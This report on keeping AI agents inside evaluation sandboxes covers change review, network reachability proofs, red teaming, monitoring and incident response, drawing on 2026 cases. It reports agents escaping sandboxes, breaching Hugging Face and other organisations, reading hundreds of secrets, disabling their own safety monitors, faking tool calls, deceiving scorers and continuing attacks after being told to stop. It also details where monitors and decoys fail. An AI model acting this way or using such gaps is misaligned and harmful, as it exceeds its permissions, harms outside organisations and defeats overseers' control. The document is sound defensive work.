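People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask for a single decision on a whole plan, and others that allow some actions, warn about some and refuse the rest. Approving a whole plan saves time, but PocketOS's agent departed from its task after starting it, so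 the most damaging actions still need their own check.

The classifier would be a poor final barrier for those actions because, although it caught 89 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands, it let 116 through. It is better suited to the many commands with reversible effects. For deleting a database, it makes more sense to remove the agent's permission and have a person who rarely gets approval requests approve the exceptions.

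All these measures take work to maintain. A company with 20 agents and three environments needs up to 60 identities and a service that issues their tokens automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Mandatory peer review can also slow an urgent repair at night, when only one engineer is awake. The company can keep an emergency credential for that engineer on a device no agent uses, and review every use of it the next morning.

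## Reviewing changes and retesting the separation

Engineers keep changing the systems around an agent, so limiting its access is ongoing work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Someone has to review changes before they take effect, check the running configuration, and keep testing whether anything inside the sandbox can get out.

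### Which changes need a review

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems. Its control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to decide which types of change need approval, consider the security effects of each proposal, and record the decision. Choosing the types is the hard part, because reviewers won't hear about a change that its author doesn't regard as a security matter. For a sandbox, at least seven types of change should require approval.

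| Type of change | Example | How it can open a route |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule | An engineer opens a port for an update | Agents can contact a new destination |
| Identity | A token gains permission to write | Agents can change a system they could only read |
| Shared service | The build team starts using the sandbox's package mirror | Agents can influence what the builds run |
| Rebuild | Somebody restores a server from last month's configuration | A route that the team has since closed reopens |
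| Supplier setting | A hosting company adds an operation to its existing tokens | An old token can do more than its owner approved |
| Connector | An agent that reads customers' emails gets a tool for restarting servers | A stranger's email can affect production |
| Agent | The sandbox gets a more capable model or longer runs | Agents find a route that earlier ones missed |

The last type is easy to overlook because the sandbox stays the same. AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier models and was slow to revisit that decision as models improved.

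NIST recommends a separate approved configuration for test environments, since they need more flexibility than live ones. The extra flexibility makes sense for the software inside a sandbox but not for its boundary. An engineer may need to change a package version within the hour, but a change to the network rules should get the same scrutiny as a change to production.

### Does the change complete a route?

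A reviewer can use the two lists from the route inventory to check whether a proposed change would connect the sandbox to production. The first list contains the sandbox and everything it can influence, and the second contains production and everything that can influence it. A change completes a route if it adds an edge from anything on the first list to anything on the second.

If A is on the first list but B isn't on the second, the change doesn't complete a route yet, but B and everything it can influence join the first list, so the next reviewer will see them there. Similarly, if B is on the second list but A isn't on the first, A and everything that can influence it join the second list.

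In the earlier example of the log store, two reviewers each approved a harmless-looking link, and together the links let an agent restart live services. With the lists, the first reviewer would have put the log store on the sandbox's list. Four months later, the second reviewer would have found the log store on that list and the maintenance tool on the production list, without needing to know anything about the sandbox.

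The lists also make it practical to check combinations of changes. At the rate of change used earlier, half a year brings 1,040 changes, which form 540,280 pairs, far too many to examine. If each change adds one edge, looking up both ends of every new edge takes only 2,080 lookups. The reviewer then catches the second change of a dangerous pair, if somebody recorded the first.

Controls CA-3 and CA-9 in the catalogue also apply here. CA-3 covers exchanges of information between systems, and one of its optional additions calls for organisations to identify transitive exchanges and stop them if they can't verify the safeguards further along. NIST calls this necessary for mission-essential systems. Few people would consider a test sandbox mission-essential, so a team that prioritises systems by importance may skip a check that the sandbox needs. CA-9 covers connections inside a system and requires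 the organisation to decide in advance when each one will end.

NIST also suggests including security staff on the board that approves changes, because a change can have side effects that its author doesn't expect. For selected systems, two qualified people must approve and carry out each change. These measures cover only the changes that people submit, and the catalogue has no data on how many errors they prevent.

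### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

Control SC-7, which covers a system's boundary, allows connections to outside networks only through managed interfaces such as firewalls. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces this rule. An addition to the control covers exceptions at connections to outside telecommunications services. According to SPARTA's *SC-7(4)*, a page in a reference on the security of space systems, the organisation must record why it needs each exception and for how long, review the exceptions at intervals, and remove those it no longer needs.

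The same rule suits any exception to a sandbox's boundary, but an exception with a recorded end date stays open until something removes it. It is safer if the firewall, or a script that manages it, does this automatically. Suppose engineers add two exceptions a week and need each for three days. With automatic removal, an average of 0.9 exceptions are open at any time. If people remove them only at a quarterly review, the average is 13, and with a yearly review it is 52. NIST lets each organisation set the interval between reviews, so a company could review yearly and still follow the text.

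Every exception also needs an owner who can explain it. Network managers told Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (*Header Space Analysis*, 2012) that they keep many old access rules because they are afraid to remove them. If an exception has an end date, it expires unless somebody asks to keep it, and the person who requested it is more likely to still be around to explain it.

The main drawback is that a rule may expire while a job still depends on it. Removing rules during working hours and warning the owner a week earlier reduces the disruption. If the owner wants to renew, the reviewer has to check the two lists again, because a link that was harmless in March may complete a route by June. A team that renews the same exception every month should either add it to the approved design or find another way to do the work.

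### Comparing the running system with the declared one

Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* that unreviewed changes are common inside most networks, even at organisations that require approval. They also found that most organisations still make changes by hand. In that case, the exact change may not exist until an engineer logs in to a router and types it, so the reviewer can only approve a description.

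A simple check is to keep the approved configuration in files and have a program compare it with the running configuration every hour. The program has to list everything in the account, including items the files don't mention, or it would miss additions such as the load balancers that OpenAI's agents created on 19 July. NIST suggests automatic responses to unauthorised changes, including halting a system. For a sandbox, a proportionate response would be to refuse new runs until somebody has explained the difference.

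The first comparison may produce a long list of differences. Brown and colleagues write that Batfish always finds errors and inconsistencies when engineers run it on a network that has evolved for years. Engineers often leave these alone unless the risk is serious, because a repair can introduce another error, but they are more willing to fix new ones. A sandbox team could do the same with differences that don't affect the boundary. It would first need to fix any that complete a route across it, because an agent can use an old route as easily as a new one.

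If the approved files themselves allow internet access by mistake, the running system will match them perfectly.

### How to prove that no packet can get from A to B

A team can also find mistakes in the design by calculating what traffic the configuration allows. Networks carry traffic in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains its addresses and other delivery information, followed by its data. Firewalls and routers mostly use the header to decide what to do with a packet. Testing every possible header would take far too long, so Kazemian and colleagues work with sets of headers.

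They treat a header as a row of *L* zeros and ones, which gives 2ᴸ possible headers. An x stands for a position that can be either. The expression 1001xxxx therefore covers 16 headers at once. The analysis has five steps:

1. Start at A with all possible headers, written as a row of x's.
2. At the first device, keep only the headers that its rules let through. If the device rewrites headers, for example by changing an address, rewrite the set in the same way.
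3. Follow each link to the next device and repeat, along every path to B.
4. Combine the sets that arrive at B. If they are all empty, the configuration allows no packet to get from A to B.
5. If something arrives, work backwards through the devices to find out which headers A would have to send.

Kazemian and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose packet headers have only eight positions. After the second router, some packets go straight to a switch in front of B, and others first pass through a device that translates addresses.

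| Stage | Headers that can still reach B or the next device | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving A | xxxxxxxx | 256 |
| After the first router | 1001xxxx and 0011xxxx | 32 |
| After the firewall | 1001xx10 and 0011xx10 | 8 |
| After the second router | 10011x10 and 10010x10 | 4 |
| Arriving at B | 01011x10 and 10010x10 | 4 |

Packets can get from A to B with four possible headers. The translator has changed the first three positions of two of them from 100 to 010. If an engineer saw 01011x10 arriving at B and blocked that pattern at the firewall, the packets would still get through, because they have a different header when they reach the firewall. Working backwards from B gives 10011x10 and 10010x10, so the pattern to block is 1001xx10, which covers both.

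The researchers tried the method on Stanford University's main network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. Preparing the model took 151 seconds, and checking what could pass from the student dormitories to the computer science department took another 13. The check confirmed all the restrictions the administrator had noted in the configuration. The tool also found 12 paths on which packets could loop. Two virtual networks each had protection against loops, but nothing protected against a loop that ran through both. A review of either network alone would probably have missed such a loop.

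Kazemian and colleagues took their data from devices that were already running. Batfish can start from a proposed configuration, so an engineer can run it before making the change. It simulates how the routers would exchange information until their forwarding tables stop changing. It then builds a graph in which each edge is labeled with the packets that can cross it. Starting with a set of packets at A, Batfish passes the set along the edges, removes the packets that the labels exclude, and merges the sets that meet at each node. When another round adds nothing new, the set at B contains the packets that can reach it from A. If packets reach B when they shouldn't, Batfish shows one that gets through and one that doesn't, so the engineer can compare them.

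The largest of the 11 real networks that Brown and colleagues tested had 2,735 devices and almost 16 million routes between network addresses. Batfish could analyse its configuration and answer 100 questions about it in about five minutes, fast enough to run for every proposed change. In *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Chang and colleagues aim for immediate checks in networks where every proposed change passes through a central controller.

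These tools find real errors. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that an early version of Batfish found many violations in two large university networks. The operators confirmed most of them as configuration errors and fixed several within a day. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who expected to change two devices but learned through repeated checks that ten needed updates. But this evidence comes from the tools' developers and consists of examples of errors found. It doesn't compare similar networks with and without the tools, and it doesn't concern AI agents.

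### What the proof leaves out

A proof of this kind, like the traffic-tracing tools described earlier, misses routes on which a package mirror sends packets on an agent's behalf. Kazemian and colleagues leave a packet's data out of their model because they assume it doesn't affect how devices handle the packet, but a mirror acts on that data.

A team can partly make up for this by asking the same question with each shared service as the starting point. If packets can get from the container to the mirror and from the mirror to the internet, the graph should include both edges.

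The analysis also describes a single moment. If a port opens for 20 minutes during maintenance and the tool takes a snapshot every hour, the tool has a one-in-three chance of recording the open port. With daily snapshots, the chance is 1.4 per cent. Recording every change as it happens would avoid this gap.

Real devices can also behave differently from the model. Brown and colleagues found that most of these modelling errors came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its settings refer to an undefined policy. They now compare Batfish's predictions with real device software in small test networks, which has greatly reduced the number of errors but doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

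By default, Batfish leaves out packets that are unlikely in normal use, to spare engineers irrelevant results. It uses different defaults for questions about security. A packet with a forged source address may be irrelevant to an office network, but an agent that controls its own machine can send one. Someone checking a sandbox should therefore make sure the analysis includes forged addresses and every machine an agent could take over.

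### Connection attempts that should fail

A live test can catch errors in the model because it uses the real devices. The script from the first acceptance test can run again on a schedule, and every attempt to reach the outside should fail. The script needs to start from a container the harness launched in the usual way, with the same image and identity as a real run, because a special test machine may have different rules.

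The schedule should also include connection attempts from the shared services, since an agent may take one over. If the script crashes or sends no result, the harness should treat that as a failed test, because otherwise a broken script will look the same as a closed sandbox.

Organisations should retest the separation straight away after a rebuild, a new network rule or a new credential, as well as on a regular schedule. After OpenAI rebuilt its mirror on 6 July, agents got out again within 47 hours. A weekly test at a fixed time would have had a 28 per cent chance of falling in that period. In its catalogue, NIST also asks organisations to verify the affected safeguards after a change.

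A team can measure how well the test works by opening known routes in a copy of the environment and counting how many the test finds. If it finds eight out of ten, its estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The estimate is probably too high, because the team can only open routes it has thought of.

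The tests carry little risk, but they need credentials to start containers and log in to shared services, and those credentials have to be kept where agents can't find them. An engineer may also add a firewall exception to stop the test traffic from setting off alarms. That exception could give agents a route into production, and the test would no longer check the rules that apply to them.

### Automated red teams

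An attacker can invent attempts that are not in the test scripts. A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. NIST treats red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break in under agreed rules and within limits on time and resources. Few organisations could afford to have people run these exercises after every change, so OpenAI wants AI agents to run them.

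OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. The tools are meant to look for weaknesses across software, supporting services and configuration together, because a combination of weaknesses may matter more than any single one. The company's existing security teams are running the first assessments, and it is working towards agents that test continuously with less human direction. It also plans automated probes to check whether safeguards still work. OpenAI argues that this kind of testing will improve as models do, which would help the tests keep pace with the agents in the sandbox.

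OpenAI's August report included plans but no results. The best evidence that the approach could work is the incident itself, in which agents found several previously unknown flaws in the mirror. A red team might still not find such flaws first, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and only some of them got involved.

A red team that makes too few attempts can miss a route that a large evaluation later finds. Suppose each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a route. A red team that does 50 independent runs has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it, but an evaluation with 20,000 runs is almost certain to. The red team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the route before the evaluation does. Giving its agents the configuration and source code, which agents in an ordinary evaluation don't usually have, should reduce that number.

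A red-team agent that succeeds has escaped its sandbox, so it needs the same precautions as the trial escapes that Anthropic recommends, including close supervision and ideally a second sandbox. A copy of the environment inside the second sandbox may lack a mistake that exists in the real one, so some tests still have to run in the real environment, while no other agents are working.

Successful red teams also produce working attacks and credentials. These results need to go where no sandbox can read them, because in July, agents used key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's cache. They also need to stay out of ordinary training data, because rewarding red-team agents for escapes could strengthen the habit of probing, as OpenAI's training did.

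Finally, the tests can disrupt the services they check. Agents unintentionally overloaded OpenAI's mirror in early July. Testers need request limits and a way to stop all red-team agents at once, even when every agent follows its instructions.

### How long a route stays open

The value of a test depends on how often it runs and how likely it is to find an open route. Suppose a team tests every *T* days and each test finds a given open route with probability *d*. If the route opens at a random moment, the first test comes after *T*/2 days on average. It takes an average of 1/*d* tests to find the route, so the tests after the first add *T*(1/*d* − 1) days. If the team closes the route as soon as it finds it, the route stays open for an average of

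*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) days.

For a weekly test with an 80 per cent detection rate, that is 7 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 5.25 days. For a quarterly test with a 50 per cent rate, it is 91 × (2 − 0.5), or about 137 days.

The average number of open routes is the rate at which they open multiplied by how long they stay open. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.04 routes per week, the weekly test leaves an average of 0.04 × 5.25/7 = 0.03 routes open, compared with 0.78 for the quarterly test. The last column assumes routes open independently.

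| Test | Average time open | Average number of open routes | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, finds 80% | 0.75 days | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Weekly, finds 80% | 5.25 days | 0.03 | 3% |
| Weekly, finds 50% | 10.5 days | 0.06 | 6% |
| Quarterly, finds 80% | 68 days | 0.39 | 32% |
| Quarterly, finds 50% | 137 days | 0.78 | 54% |

Running a mediocre test more often can be better than improving it. A daily test that finds only 20 per cent of open routes would leave each one open for 4.5 days on average, slightly less time than the weekly test that finds 80 per cent. This favours simple scripts run often over elaborate quarterly audits, as long as each test has an independent chance of finding what the last one missed.

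Repairs add to these times. If closing a route takes three days after its discovery, the weekly figure rises from 5.25 to 8.25 days, and testing more often does not shorten the repair. Stopping new runs as soon as a test finds a route would protect outsiders during those three days.

The formula fails when a test never tries a particular route. For that route *d* is zero, so 1/*d* has no finite value, and the route stays open until somebody finds it another way. An average detection rate hides this problem. Suppose a weekly test always finds 80 per cent of the routes that open but never tries the other 20 per cent. Its average detection rate is 80 per cent, so the formula gives 0.03 open routes. But the untested routes accumulate at 0.008 a week. After a year, there are on average 0.43 open routes, about 14 times as many as the formula predicts. Testing daily would reduce that only to 0.42.

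The three failed connection attempts on 6 July may be a real example, because repeating them every hour would probably have given the same reassuring result while agents got out another way.

A team can use the formula to find such a blind spot. If each weekly test has an 80 per cent chance of finding a route, four tests in a row will miss it only 0.16 per cent of the time. So if a red team or an outsider finds a route that has been open for a month, the scheduled test has probably never tried it. The team should add that route to the test and look for others of the same kind.

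## Detecting a crossing and stopping the agents

Even with regular tests, some routes stay open for days, and a route that no test tries may stay open for years. If an agent finds one first, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and how quickly they can stop the runs. In most of the 2026 crossings, people took far longer to notice the crossing than to stop the runs.

### How people noticed the crossings of 2026

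The last column runs from the first known crossing to the point when the operator stopped the runs or began to stop them.

| Operator of the agents | First known crossing | First signal | Who noticed | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (activity against Hugging Face) | 13 May | A sighting by staff around 26 May, then alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | OpenAI | 67 days |
| Anthropic | January | Old transcripts, from 23 July | Anthropic | About six months |
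| Google | May | A message from its evaluator in late July | Irregular | The agents stopped by themselves |
| AISI | 25 July | Unusual data transfers on 28 July | AISI's security team | Three days |
| Trajectory Labs | 20 October | Activity on Epoch AI's website the same day | Epoch AI, the target | 13 days |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The January crossing was discovered later. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of its alert. Both organisations say live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner.

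Google's agents got into three companies' systems and stopped each time, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. But Google didn't find out for about two months.

Some targets, such as Epoch AI and Hugging Face, noticed the intruder before the operator did, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed nothing. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the department received a warning on 25 September, 100 days later. The department found no impact, and nobody has confirmed whose agents they were.

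The table includes only crossings that someone noticed, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. Some of the dates may also turn out to be earlier, since Cable and colleagues found signs of agent activity from as early as March.

### The signals OpenAI missed

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in the package mirror, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told.

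On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a sweep of network ports in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff had already established that the activity was happening outside the test, but they still advised that the run didn't have to stop. They may have seen the sweep as normal, since a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce attacks.

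The alert on 5 July led to the discovery that agents had taken over the mirror. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. The connection was less obvious then than it is now, because Hugging Face has many customers and many other companies run agents. But OpenAI had found its own mirror under agents' control 12 days before contacting Hugging Face. When an attack by AI agents is reported, any company that runs such tests should compare the dates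 and targets with its own logs.

The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 passwords and keys in OpenAI's cloud and took control of the machine running their container.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion by catching its agents in May. In September he found that they had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He may be right, but OpenAI would also have had to stop the agents. It caught some of the activity on 27 June and let the run continue.

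A shared log of boundary violations might have changed that decision. If the responders in June had read the May team's observation, they would have known that agents in the same environment had already reached the internet. Each team saw odd behaviour that looked tolerable on its own, as each damaged seal did to the engineers in Vaughan's study of *Challenger*.

### Network logs

A network log records which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. If a sandbox should have no outside traffic, a single outside connection justifies an alert. This rule is simple and produces few false alarms. It would probably have detected Anthropic's agents at their first contact with the internet.

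Network logs are much less useful when a test permits internet access. AISI's agents could use GitHub, so for three days their activity there looked like permitted traffic. The alert came only when an agent sent data through Tor, an anonymity network that hides where traffic comes from. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have noticed much later.

When agents share a service such as a package mirror, the log at the edge of the network shows the mirror contacting a website, but not which of several thousand agents made the request. Staff can compare the times with the mirror's own log, but this helps only if each run has its own credential.

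The logs also need protection from the agents. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Logs are safer in a separate account where sensors can add records but not change or delete them.

### Alerts on identity use

An identity alert fires when an account or key does something it doesn't normally do. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was an identity alert, raised because the mirror's accounts had begun making requests that a package server doesn't usually make.

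When thousands of agents share a credential, almost any use of it can look normal. An agent that inherits an engineer's account is also hard to distinguish from the engineer. Giving each run and each agent a separate identity therefore makes crossings easier to detect, in addition to limiting access.

The main blind spot is that operators see only the identities they manage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's production system from 11 to 13 July with credentials that belonged to Hugging Face and its users, and OpenAI reports no alert from those days. Its monitoring caught the agents about a week later, on 19 July, when activity directed at OpenAI's own systems set off an alert. According to the company, that activity hadn't contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion.

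### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential grants no access, and nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt to use it should raise an alert. OpenAI is adding similar traps to its research environments. The large number of requests to Epoch AI's decoy suggests that agents searching for a way in may try almost anything that looks promising.

A decoy cannot detect an agent that never comes across it. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent that leaves its sandbox has a 30 per cent chance of trying a decoy. One such agent would probably not trigger an alert, but with ten independent agents the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If the agents can leave one another notes, the first to recognise the decoy can warn the rest, which lowers the chance of an alert.

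In capture-the-flag exercises, the agent is supposed to use credentials that it finds on its target, so a decoy credential has to be somewhere the exercise doesn't lead, such as the settings of the package mirror. If each location has a different decoy, responders can also tell where the agent has been.

### Automated reading of transcripts

A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned, and it usually includes the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. A second model can read transcripts during a run and flag anything suspicious. This can give an earlier warning than network logs, since an agent often writes about its plan before carrying it out. OpenAI found that its agents' reasoning was very explicit about attempts to deceive the automated scorer.

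An agent doesn't always acknowledge that it has crossed into a live system. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 rarely labelled the evidence around it as real. A monitor that searches only for admissions of wrongdoing would have found little, so a monitor also has to check whether the agent's commands contact anything outside the exercise.

The model reading the transcripts also makes mistakes. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that in the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, AI readers repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, and that some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation of roughly 1,300 very long transcripts used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, including their experiments. Few organisations could afford to study every run that closely.

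A transcript can also mislead. MINT Research notes at least 96 of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The monitor should therefore read a record that the harness keeps outside the sandbox and compare it with the network log.

Monitoring can be missing from a workload, so a system outside the workload has to check that it is there. OpenAI found monitoring missing in several cases, as reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

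### How many transcripts someone has to read

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare crossings. Let *N* be the number of transcripts, *k* the number that contain a crossing and *n* the number somebody reads. If nobody reads the same transcript twice, the chance of missing every crossing is approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ.

Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample, a reviewer would have to read about 55,400 transcripts, or 39.3 per cent of the total. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 9,200 hours. The sample size comes from setting the chance of missing all six, about (1 − *n*/*N*)⁶, to 0.05, where *n* is the number of transcripts read and *N* is the total.

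The team would have to read about 139,800 transcripts, nearly the whole set, for a 95 per cent chance of finding all six crossings. This assumes that readers recognise every crossing they see. If they overlook one in five, the team would have to read about 69,300 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

An automated reader can read every transcript, but false alarms become a problem. If it caught 90 per cent of crossings and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary runs, then among Anthropic's 141,006 runs it would flag about 141 harmless ones and five or six real crossings. About one flag in 27 would be real. A few people could check those flags in a week.

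Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. At that scale, the same reader would produce about 481,000 false alarms. A stricter reader would produce fewer false alarms but miss more crossings. Anthropic's first search found only six of the seven affected runs now known, so finding no new cases in the larger search is reassuring but not conclusive.

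Combining records can leave people with fewer runs to review. If the network log shows that only 300 runs contacted anything outside the sandbox, people can start with those. Checking a random sample of the other runs is still worthwhile, because a crossing may have left no trace in the network log.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly for its internal coding agents. It has since extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. OpenAI claims that the system it had in August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

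There was plausibly time to detect and stop the agents. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, a little over three days later. They also discussed their plans openly on the message board.

But OpenAI made this claim in retrospect, about an incident it had already studied in detail. OpenAI says hindsight helped it improve how it detects this sort of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on known cases should do well on those cases. OpenAI hasn't published how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same week. Redwood Research notes that the outside reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's developers hadn't seen, mixed with a normal week's runs.

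Even if the claim is correct, paging responders doesn't stop an agent. The 27 June alert reached responders who understood much of what was happening, but the breach still occurred two weeks later.

### Who may stop a run, and when

Whoever is on call should be able to halt any run without permission from the team that owns it, because a researcher with a deadline has a reason to hope that the alert is false. At OpenAI, staff who receive a page can now end the experiment. The company is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and a system to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

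OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If those staff can't conclusively show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders let the activity continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof of a false alarm to let it continue, and their own investigation had shown that the alert was real.

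On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33. Agents began reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43, so the rule could have prevented this if staff had found and halted the right runs quickly.

An agent can still do a lot in an hour. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from an intrusion that lasted roughly 108 hours, an average of about 163 an hour. For the most serious alerts, such as a confirmed connection from a sandbox that should have none, it makes sense to pause the run automatically and then investigate.

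Pausing the agents at every alert causes some needless pauses. If one alert in 27 is real, pausing every time is worthwhile when a crossing does more than 27 times as much harm as a needless pause. That is likely for a cybersecurity test, where a pause wastes some computing time and causes a delay. It is less clear for a training run on thousands of expensive chips, so an operator may want to cut off the agents' tools and network access while the rest of the system keeps running.

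Telling the agent to stop isn't a reliable control, so the harness or the host machine has to end the run. Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test and found it "very difficult to shift" the model away from its attack once it had begun. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that this held even after the company told the model it was dealing with real developers.

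### Cutting access and keeping the evidence

Cutting egress comes first because one change at the network boundary can affect every agent, while finding all the runs takes longer. OpenAI began stopping its evaluations on 19 July and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running on 29 July. The block has to cover the shared services, and staff have to apply it somewhere the agents can't undo it. They also have to switch off any scheduler that replaces failed runs.

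Next, staff pause the virtual machines, which stops them from doing any more harm and lets investigators copy them later. Deleting them would be quicker, but it would destroy whatever was in memory.

The team then revokes every credential that the agents had or could have read. Deleting the accounts the agents created isn't enough if they also hold the key that signs new credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July, but its agents had the signing key and could have made more accounts until staff replaced it. Only the owners can revoke credentials that belong to outsiders, which is one reason to contact them early.

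Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for working out what caused an incident and which data an analysis needs. For a crossing, the team should keep at least:

- the full transcripts, including reasoning and tool results
- the exact version of the model, the prompt and the harness settings
- network and identity logs from the sandbox and every shared service
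- copies of the disks, caches and container images
- a record of what responders changed, and when

A team needs the model version to replay the run, as Anthropic did to find out why its agents had continued. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised mirror on 5 July, before bringing the rebuilt copy online. A team in a hurry might have wiped that storage and lost the record of the agents' notes.

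Some of the evidence may be on public websites. SC Media reports that an outside security team retrieved 510 files that the agents had stored in two Hugging Face repositories, including files taken from the company. Those files covered less than nine hours of the attack. Such material should be copied and then quickly taken down. Code that an agent has left on other people's machines keeps working after the run ends, so the owners need to know where to look for it.

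### Telling those affected

The operator should tell the owner of an affected system as soon as it has reasonable evidence, even if the investigation is incomplete. Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI the morning after the first event. Anthropic had identified its July incidents by Friday 24 July and sent its notices the following Monday. At the end of that week it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

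A useful message to the production system's owner gives the times in UTC, the addresses and accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, which credentials the owner should replace, and the name of a person who can answer questions. The owner can use these details to search its own logs, which may show actions that the transcripts don't.

Legal duties depend on what the agent did and where. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many breaches of personal data to be reported to the authorities within 72 hours of the responsible organisation becoming aware of them. If an agent has copied customer records, the system's owner may therefore have to file a report within three days of the operator's call.

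Article 73 of the EU's AI Act deals with serious AI incidents. According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the article and its 2025 draft guidance cover what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate. The article may not cover many of the crossings of 2026, because it applies to high-risk systems on the EU market and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale.

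That leaves much of the reporting to the developers' discretion. OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing, Infosecurity Magazine reports. On 16 September, OpenAI committed to investigating and reporting such cases. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' sources said most of these cases are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

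The rules differ between countries and may change, so the response plan should name a lawyer for staff to contact when they contact the security team. Legal advice shouldn't delay the first message to anyone whose passwords an agent has just copied.

### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI restarted too early on 7 July, and so did Trajectory Labs after the first event at Epoch AI. Both had changed the setup in response to what they found, but the agents still had a connection they could use to get outside the sandbox.

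Before a restart, the team should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Do we know how the agents got out, and have we removed that link rather than only the flaw they used?
- Do connection attempts from the sandbox and from every shared service now fail?
- Have we replaced every credential that the agents could have read?
- Have we removed the notes, keys and code that they left behind?
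- Does a harmless test event set off the alert and reach the person on call?
- Can that person stop all the runs, and have we timed it?

If the team can't find out how the agents got out, it can still restart them on a network with no outside connection and no shared services.

Somebody outside the evaluation team should decide whether to resume, since the people waiting for results will want to. OpenAI now approves each type of work separately and sets conditions on the environment, network, prompt, monitoring and review. After July, even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests didn't restart automatically.

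Starting with a few closely watched runs is sensible, but a trial without a crossing is weak evidence that the route is closed. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, a trial of 100 runs would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of producing a crossing even if nobody had fixed anything.
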